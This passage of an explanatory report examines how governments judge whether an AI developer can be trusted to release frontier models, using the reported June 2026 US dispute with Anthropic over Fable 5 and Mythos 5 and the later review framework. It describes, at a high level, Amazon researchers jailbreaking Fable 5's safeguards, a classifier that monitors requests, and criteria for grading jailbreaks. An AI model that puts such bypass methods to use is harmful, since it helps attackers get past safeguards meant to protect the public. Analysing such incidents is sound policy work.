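# Government trust in AI developers: how a company could be judged fit to release frontier AI

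## What does it mean for a government to trust an AI developer?

In June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Officials quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust* said this was partly because they had lost confidence in the company's ability to safeguard sensitive technology. A developer, the company that trains an AI model and decides when to release it, usually knows more about the model than any official does. A government that allows a powerful model to be released therefore relies on what the developer tells it and on how the developer behaves afterward. Testing the model can only partly show whether that reliance is justified, because it depends on the company itself.

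### Frontier models and how developers release them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A model drops out of the category as better ones overtake it. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a contract, write a program or search other people's programs for security holes. That last skill caused much of the alarm in 2026, because attackers can use it as well as the people who repair the holes.

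Developers try to contain such skills with safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. A model may refuse to write a working cyberattack even though it could write one. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict safeguards. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, Mythos 5, released the same month to only a small number of organisations, was a version of Fable without the strict biological and cyber safeguards.

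A jailbreak gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Some jailbreaks open up everything the model can do and others very little, so the existence of one does not show how dangerous a release is. Researchers at Amazon reportedly found one for Fable. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find the same ones without a jailbreak, according to the company's statement in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

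In a staged release, a developer gives a small group access to a model and widens access later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with an earlier version of Mythos. About 50 companies and organisations had access first, and the White House objected when Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, as Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reported. One stage can be a pre-release review, in which the government examines the model. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a wider release to "trusted partners". "Trusted" here describes the developer's customers and does not imply that the government trusts the developer.

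### Trust and trustworthiness

A regulator trusts a developer when it is willing to rely on the developer's statements and conduct without checking each one. This follows the definition in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which concerns relations inside organisations. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the trusting side, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". An agency that repeats every test and reads every log has no need to trust the developer. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also point out that cooperation does not prove trust, because people cooperate with those they distrust when someone powerful is ready to punish cheating.

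Even a government that inspected everything would need to trust the developer. According to a lecture text on the University of Cambridge website, people need trust because all guarantees are incomplete. A frontier model's safeguard, for example, can pass every test before release and fail against a jailbreak a week later. What happens next depends on how quickly the developer notices, whom it tells and what it fixes.

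A developer is trustworthy if it has the qualities that would justify a regulator's reliance on it. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill bases her argument on the difference between trust and trustworthiness. She calls more trust a stupid aim, though politicians and executives commonly say society needs it, because trust can be misplaced. The clients of the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted him and lost their savings. A sensible person wants to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, or in her words "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust". Only other people can decide to trust a company, so it cannot rebuild their trust for them. It can only be trustworthy and supply usable evidence of it.

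Misplaced mistrust also does harm. O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, mentions parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. An AI regulator can make either mistake, by approving a careless company's model or by holding back a careful company's model and its benefits.

O'Neill acknowledges that judging trustworthiness is harder than her formula suggests, because untrustworthy parties must hide what they are or they would fail at once. In private life people can rely on repeated dealings, but public institutions are opaque and their expertise is hard to follow, so outsiders use indirect evidence such as audits, declared conflicts of interest and professional qualifications. Some of that evidence is poor. O'Neill describes accountability systems that reward box-ticking and pull professionals away from the work they are supposed to do well. She also rejects popularity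 as a proxy for trustworthiness. By her reasoning, a regulator could learn from a developer's million satisfied customers that people trust the company, but not whether it deserves their trust.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

O'Neill's test is whether a person is competent, honest and reliable. Mayer and colleagues reviewed about two dozen earlier accounts and settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. In their account, each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others, but a serious lack of any one can undermine trust.

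**Ability** covers the skills that let a party perform within a specific domain. Mayer and colleagues write that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" O'Neill would trust a certain schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. A company that trains a brilliant model has shown one ability, but a regulator deciding on release needs to know about others: whether the company can detect dangerous capabilities before release, build safeguards that hold, protect the model from theft and keep track of who has access. During the June dispute, David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI czar, wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities, and he saw no contradiction in defending the order against the company.

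**Benevolence** is the extent to which the trusting party believes that the other wants to help it for reasons other than profit. An example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague for no reward. No company feels that way about a government agency, so the nearest equivalent is probably a developer's willingness to put public safety ahead of revenue when the two conflict and nobody is forcing it to.

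Motives of this kind are hard for outsiders to judge. In April Anthropic said that Mythos was too dangerous for public release, which looks like a costly act of restraint. Sacks and other White House advisers speculated that the company was also short of computing power, which could explain the same decision.

A second difficulty is that benevolence in the 1995 model means goodwill towards the *trustor*, and when the trustor is a government, this can become friendliness towards whoever holds office. The Hindustan Times report notes that the administration had criticised Anthropic for its ties to organisations that donate to liberal causes and for having former Biden officials on its payroll. Neither complaint concerns the safety of an AI model. A regulator that borrows the concept should change the 1995 model to ask about goodwill towards the public.

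**Integrity** means that the trusted party holds to a set of principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues require both parts because a firm could consistently pursue profit at all costs, a principle the trusting party may not accept. They list past consistency, credible reports from third parties, and actions that match words as evidence of integrity. For an AI company, integrity means following its published safety policies, reporting bad test results as fully as good ones, and correcting what it told officials when it is no longer true.

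The same failure can reflect a lack of ability or a lack of integrity. Suppose a developer gives a model to more customers than it declared. It may have kept messy records, which is a failure of ability, or concealed the extra customers, which is a failure of integrity. Better record-keeping would help with the first problem but do very little about the second. A regulator that says only that it has "lost trust" doesn't tell the developer which problem to fix.

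A model of trust between individuals may not fully carry over to a state and a corporation. Its creators warn that it may not generalise beyond relationships within organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise describes trust between persons as the dominant paradigm in philosophy, with trust in groups and institutions as a further topic. Companies differ from people in that the executive who made a promise may leave, and new investors may want something else. But a company, unlike a software product, does have motives of a sort. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) argues that trust in an artefact rests mainly on competence and reliability, while trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. The paper proposes audits, shared incident reports and other ways for developers to show trustworthiness through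 behaviour that outsiders can verify, but concedes that motives are mostly beyond the scope of these mechanisms.

The 1995 model also includes the trusting party's general propensity to trust. Two officials may therefore reach different conclusions from the same file, and a change of administration may alter a company's standing even if the company has done nothing new.

### Model, use and developer

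A regulator can judge the model (what it can do and how well its safeguards hold), a use of it (who gets it and for what), or the developer (the company and its practices). Lawyers call the last approach entity-based regulation.

Judgements about a model, its use and its developer can differ, as they did in June 2026. On the model, an official said that rival products posed no comparable risk because they did not exceed the capability level of Mythos, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). That reasoning would apply whoever had built the model. The government was more lenient about use. Two weeks after the order, it let some "trusted" US organisations have Mythos 5 again, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so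 restoring it first makes sense only if the government gave more weight to who the users were than to what the model could do. On the developer, the administration used the word "recklessness". Yet an official also told The Spokesman-Review that there was no intention of moving against Anthropic's other products, and a finding that the company was unfit would be hard to confine to two of them.

The three-way division is a way of analysing views that officials offered piecemeal and partly anonymously, and they may never have reasoned in those terms. It helps to show where people disagree. Sam Altman, chief executive of the rival developer OpenAI, accepted judgements of models but objected to judgements of use when he said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers".

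### Rules, standards and discretion

A rule fixes in advance what the law requires. A standard names a quality, such as "safe" or "fit", and leaves its application to the case. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, who call standards "principles", offer a pair of sample provisions for frontier AI:

- *Standard:* frontier AI systems "should be safe and secure".
- *Rule:* developers must evaluate their systems for dangerous capabilities by following a specified protocol.

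An official applies the rule by checking whether the developer followed the protocol, but applying the standard requires deciding how safe is safe enough. A developer could follow the protocol exactly and still release a dangerous model, if the protocol missed the danger. It could also meet the standard by a method that the protocol's drafters never thought of. Schuett and colleagues find that rules give developers more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but that they date quickly and encourage box-ticking, while standards adapt better. Most real provisions fall somewhere between the two. For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues would start mainly with standards, under close oversight, and move towards rules as knowledge improves. They note that this advice rests on assumptions, including that developers can cope with the uncertainty.

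Discretion is an official's freedom to choose between outcomes that the law leaves open. It often accompanies a standard, but either can exist without the other. If a statute requires an agency to approve every safe model, officials judge whether a model is safe, but they can't refuse one that they judge to be safe. If the statute only permits approval, they can refuse a model even when everyone agrees that it is safe. A precise rule can also leave discretion, for example over whether to punish a breach. Officials have the most discretion when they act before any criterion is in force. President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to work out which models should receive extra scrutiny, but less than two weeks later an official was faulting Anthropic for not complying with the order's voluntary testing regime.

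"Trusted to release frontier AI" is also a standard, applied to a company. Nobody can apply it without first deciding what counts as evidence and how much is enough.

### Trust as a regulatory variable

Calling trust a regulatory variable means that a regulator may make a different release decision about the same model, require more testing or set tighter conditions, depending on how far it trusts the developer. Mayer and colleagues already describe this mechanism. The trusting party compares its level of trust, *T*, with the level of risk it perceives in the situation, *R*, and takes the risk only if *T* exceeds *R*. They define *R* to exclude everything about the relationship with the other party. In the case of AI, *R* comes from the model and its intended use, and *T* from the developer.

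A regulator might treat two developers with equally capable models differently. One has reported its test results accurately for years, so the regulator accepts its latest results after a spot check. The other once left an embarrassing result out of a report, so the regulator repeats its tests, limits the first release to approved partners and asks for an updated list of users every month. The developer's standing makes the most difference when *R* is moderate. With a weak model, *R* is so low that both companies could release freely. With a model that could help cause mass deaths, *R* may exceed any trust a company could earn, and both would face the full set of checks.

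In this scheme, testing and conditions substitute for trust by reducing how much the regulator has to take on faith. They add expense and delay, and they also make it harder to judge a developer's character. Mayer and colleagues observe that good conduct under strong controls looks like a response to the controls, so observers learn little about the party's own character. A regulator that never relaxes its controls may never find out which developers would have behaved well without them. Relaxing them means accepting some risk before the evidence is complete, then revising the estimate of the developer based on what happens.

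Trust in Anthropic was one factor in how the June dispute ended. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, cited Anthropic's promises to detect and address security risks, work with the government on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also said publicly that his department had spent two weeks with Anthropic analysing and approving Fable 5 itself. The decision on the two models had changed in under three weeks, and the published statements do not show how much of the change came from the promises and how much from the analysis.

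## How did the US government come to judge Anthropic untrustworthy in June 2026?

The judgement took shape over several weeks, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources on both sides. In the order that forced the withdrawal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited officials' fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Complaints about the company itself came mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, by then an adviser to President Trump. People close to Anthropic disputed many of these complaints, usually anonymously.

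### The list of organisations with access to Mythos

Anthropic first shared Mythos in April through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations that would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) counted 12 launch partners, all US technology or financial firms. Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

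Several weeks before the June order, the company gave the administration a list of 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. Officials reviewed and approved the names. Anthropic later disclosed that roughly 50 further organisations had already received access. Together these figures come to a little over 210, close to the about 200 firms that Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported for early June in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

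Officials and Anthropic disagree about how open the company was about the additions. In a Washington Post report that The Spokesman-Review carried, officials said that Anthropic did not identify the new recipients for days, and that senior officials began to consider using export controls to get the technology back. When Anthropic did provide the names, the officials said, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told the Post that the company had not withheld a partner's name and had shared it with national security partners. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic told one part of the government while another was still waiting for an answer.

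The White House went further in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), alleging that the recipient had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, but it offered no public evidence. Other news accounts identified the recipient as SK Telecom. Herrera and Nolan reported that SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. Nobody disputes that Anthropic cut off the recipient's access, and a source close to Anthropic said it did so quickly once the government asked.

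"They expanded it too far and wide," said one official quoted in The Spokesman-Review. Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to go ahead with export controls at that stage, but others in the administration advised against such a drastic step.

None of the officials quoted pointed to a rule or agreement that Anthropic broke by adding organisations. But the White House had objected to an earlier expansion and then checked 111 names one list at a time, so the company had good reason to know that officials cared who received the model. Telling them about another 50 recipients only after adding them was a poor way to keep their confidence.

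### The release of Fable 5 and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in the preceding weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous capabilities. The company said it had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks already affected every safeguard in the industry.

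Accounts differ on whether the government approved the release. Anthropic told Axios that it had received explicit approval. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. The Commerce Department's review and testing had not revealed significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Any approval was informal, because officials had no formal role in approving releases at the time. The executive order of 2 June only asked companies to submit models voluntarily. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had described this release to Anthropic as the first test case for the order. If so, the company knew that officials would be watching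 how it behaved, but it may not have known what they would be looking for.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards and produced information about software vulnerabilities. Amazon told Anthropic first. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call he had scheduled for another purpose, two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan. The officials encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, and stressed that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all developers' frontier models.

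Other accounts make the warning look less accidental. Fortune cited a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, declined to discuss the details.

### The directive of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Philadelphia Inquirer put the call at 1:15 p.m. and reported that Anthropic asked for more information. Both models were still running when the deadline passed.

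At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received Lutnick's letter, an export-control directive (a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access to a technology). The company now needed a licence to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the US. US export law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered green-card holders and some Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance.

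Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. The company had let an informal deadline pass, but it obeyed the legal order within five hours.

Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. This is consistent with Reuters' account of the letter, carried by Dawn, in which Lutnick named foreign military intelligence users as a danger, because a company could not work out from that which flaw to repair. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group this was or how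 the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

Only part of the government's internal decision-making is public. NSA officials had pushed for controls earlier, but people familiar with the matter told The New York Times that the agency was not involved in the decision (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the claimed legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

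### The two accounts

Officials described a company that was careless about access and slow to react to a serious warning. Anthropic's side described an abrupt demand without details, over a flaw that comparable models shared. The accounts conflict on these points:

| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| When officials first threatened export controls | A couple of weeks earlier, over the foreign recipient of Mythos, the White House told Axios | On 12 June, after Amazon's findings, according to a person close to the company cited in The Spokesman-Review |
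| What officials asked for on 12 June | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Sacks's post in Fortune | Withdraw both models within 90 minutes, a source told Axios |
| How Anthropic answered | Chief executive Dario Amodei called the risk minor and refused to fix it, Sacks alleged in Albergotti | The company never refused to fix an issue, a source told Fox Business |
| Whether executives were available | The company claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach, an official told Fox Business | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes, a source told Fox Business |
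| How quickly technical staff engaged | Officials asked for experts on Friday morning and they arrived on Sunday night, according to one official cited in The Spokesman-Review | Senior technical staff met officials online throughout the weekend, according to a spokesperson cited in The Spokesman-Review |
| How serious the flaw was | It opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business | It exposed no capability unique to Mythos, according to Anthropic |

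The public evidence on the seriousness of the flaw favours Anthropic. The company later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but several officials also said, in a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Amazon's document was misleading because OpenAI's top model had the same worrying capabilities.

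Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the model had done what its makers intended. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published an open letter urging Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The first signatory, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Spokesman-Review, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty."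 More than 100 people had signed by the time Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* appeared.

The signatories were experts in software security, so they had good grounds to judge the flaw, but they had no special knowledge of what Amodei said on the phone or how promptly Anthropic had named its Mythos customers. The public has little beyond competing recollections on those questions.

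The two sides were also partly arguing about different things. Anthropic defended the model on technical grounds, while officials objected to how the company had responded to their warning. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Anthropic could have been right about the flaw and still have handled the warning badly, but a company with 90 minutes and no details can hardly investigate a warning before it answers.

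Past relations influenced the reaction. One official told Axios that some people in the administration had argued for giving Anthropic a chance when others called it a bad actor, and said, "They screwed us." Sacks and a White House official denied that the reaction was connected to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. But a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be an "attitude fix" after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". A regulator would struggle to turn that into a written requirement, and a company that disagreed politely but firmly might never meet it.

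### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By the next day the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, who also cited press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that no developer knows how to build such safeguards. An official quoted in The Spokesman-Review gave more achievable conditions, saying the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had strengthened Fable's protection against jailbreaks.

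The company also changed who represented it. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other senior officials, and Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed it to provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. That was about half as many organisations as had been using Mythos at the start of the month, and the foreign partners did not regain access. Fable 5 stayed offline. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what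 Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he attributed the decision to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke the promises set out in Lutnick's letter. Both models were available again to their respective users on 1 July, although Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over some of its Mythos partners.

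The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests to Fable 5 and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic said the classifier stopped the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers did not consider the original safeguards reckless.

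Anthropic also published four commitments of its own:

- It would give government evaluators earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help with the testing.
- It would promptly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publication.
- It would set up teams for joint research with the government and supply computing power for it.
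- It would work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

None of the four directly covers who may receive a restricted model and when the government must be told, the issue that had first damaged the company's standing. The cooperation that Lutnick required may cover it, since the company promised to work with officials on protocols for Mythos. In practice, Anthropic was by then clearing each expansion of access with the government.

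### What officials expected of a trustworthy developer

Officials never published a list of qualities that Anthropic lacked. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described the administration's approach as "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". But officials' complaints imply at least five expectations. These differ a good deal in how much warning Anthropic had and how much of the evidence outsiders can check.

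**Knowing who has access.** Officials expected Anthropic to give Mythos only to organisations whose names they had seen, and to produce an accurate list on request. They had not publicly announced such a duty, although their review of the 111 names implied one. The only public evidence is officials' figures and Anthropic's partial reply. Outsiders have not seen the full list or the messages about it, and one recipient's suspected Chinese ties remain an allegation. Officials also did not make clear whether they blamed Anthropic for poor judgement, as "too far and wide" suggests, or for concealment, as the complaint about missing names suggests. Of the five expectations, this would be the easiest to turn into a rule, because a regulator can compare a list of approved customers with a record of accounts.

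**Speed.** Anthropic learned of the 90-minute limit on the call that started it. Nobody had told developers in advance how fast they must answer a warning or send engineers to Washington. A few times are public and undisputed, such as the receipt of the directive at 5:21 p.m., but they are little help in judging whether the company was slow earlier in the day. Anthropic has since accepted that some warnings demand an immediate response. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. This policy ties the required speed to the severity of the problem, which the officials' deadline did not obviously do.

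Officials wanted candour, which meant hearing bad news early and in full. No published rule said so, but that matters less here than it does for the 90-minute deadline, because most companies would already know that regulators dislike surprises. The evidence on Anthropic's candour is mixed. Its late disclosure of about 50 recipients counts against it, if the officials' account is right, while its repeated notices about the release of Fable 5 and its public admission that the safeguards were not perfect count in its favour. One official used that admission against the company, telling Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway. If regulators treat a disclosed weakness as proof of recklessness, developers will have a reason to disclose less.

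**Strength of safeguards.** Anthropic knew that officials cared about this, because government testers had worked on Fable 5 before its release, but it could not know what standard its safeguards had to meet. The industry had no agreed way to grade how serious a jailbreak is, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act on one, as Anthropic pointed out afterwards. The company proposed four measures: how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find the technique. Amazon's finding would probably score low on the first measure, given the tests on weaker models. Of the five expectations, this one has the best public evidence, and that evidence supports the officials' judgment least.

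**Willingness to withdraw.** Officials seem to have resented Anthropic's handling of the request to withdraw Fable 5 more than anything else it did on 12 June. Sacks wrote, in the post that Albergotti quoted, that the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". No published rule required a developer to withdraw a model when an official asked by telephone. Nobody disputes that Fable 5 stayed online past the informal deadline, but accounts differ on whether Amodei refused a repair or only questioned the need for one. Anthropic said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

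The officials' view has some merit. A pause of a few days is reversible, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid, so a cautious developer might take the model down first and argue afterwards. But Fable 5 was already in wide use, and a developer that switched off its product after every unexplained call would disrupt its users as much for mistaken warnings as for sound ones. How far a refusal on 12 June should have counted against Anthropic depends on what officials told the company that afternoon, and the two sides have given incompatible accounts of that.

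## How does the US government now decide when a frontier model may be released?

By 1 July, when Anthropic's models came back online, officials had already asked a second developer, OpenAI, to hold back a release. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the administration calls its review voluntary. As of December 2026, the main published text is still Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. Most of what outsiders know about how the review works in practice comes from company statements, unnamed officials and press reports about a framework that the White House finished in August and chose not to publish.

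### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The order he signed in June was scaled back, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

Much of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review with roughly these steps:

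1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA makes the determination.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

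The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to partners, though several accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe them as a wait before public release. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access in their release schedules. The full delay before public release could be longer, because the order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before everyone else.

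The government does not approve or refuse a release at any of these steps. The benchmark determines whether it gets to see a model early. The order does not specify what result would make the model safe enough for the public, or what officials may do if they dislike what they find.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, and a later provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline ten days later came from the Commerce Department under export-control law, so it could be consistent with the disclaimer. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not sue based on the disclaimer alone.

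Early readers disagreed about how much the order would change. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it voluntary in form but pointed to the institutions it set up, including a government-managed window for pre-release review. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman quoted by JURIST, complained that companies could still release powerful systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found that the order did not require licenses and could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

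### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a new model ready before the agencies finished the framework. It launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day Commerce Secretary Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to the company's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. At their request, it first released the model to "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

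On social media, Sam Altman called it "bad news" that the model was going out in a limited preview, because OpenAI had planned to open it to everyone that day. He said the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could. On 8 July, after the public had waited 12 days, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

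OpenAI described a request and cited no legal order. In the statements quoted, it also gave no reason for the request, such as a jailbreak or a worrying test result. In Anthropic's case, officials at least pointed to a flaw and to a foreign customer. It is also not public what officials learned during the 12 days that made a broad launch acceptable on 8 July.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

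OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, and the White House said it was working with many more companies, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report based on Axios. The criteria for covered models and the testing method would go only to developers and researchers who needed them. On 4 August, officials discussed the framework at the White House with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

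According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell from public information which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would remove one of the few outside checks on what a developer and the US government conclude between themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release in June.

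Officials at the August meeting told companies that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, which users can download and customise, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported an exemption.

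Exempting open-weight models makes some practical sense, because a voluntary American scheme has little hold over a Chinese company, and testing only American open models would burden developers that the administration wants to encourage. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that he wanted to support open-source AI in the US. But an open-weight release is also the hardest kind to undo. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 because every request passed through its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Open models can also be powerful. The Straits Times noted that recent Chinese systems rivalled top American ones, and that Amodei had wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. If the aim is to find dangerous cyber capabilities before attackers can use them, the exemption leaves a gap, because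 attackers can run open models on their own machines without any supervision.

### Trusted partners

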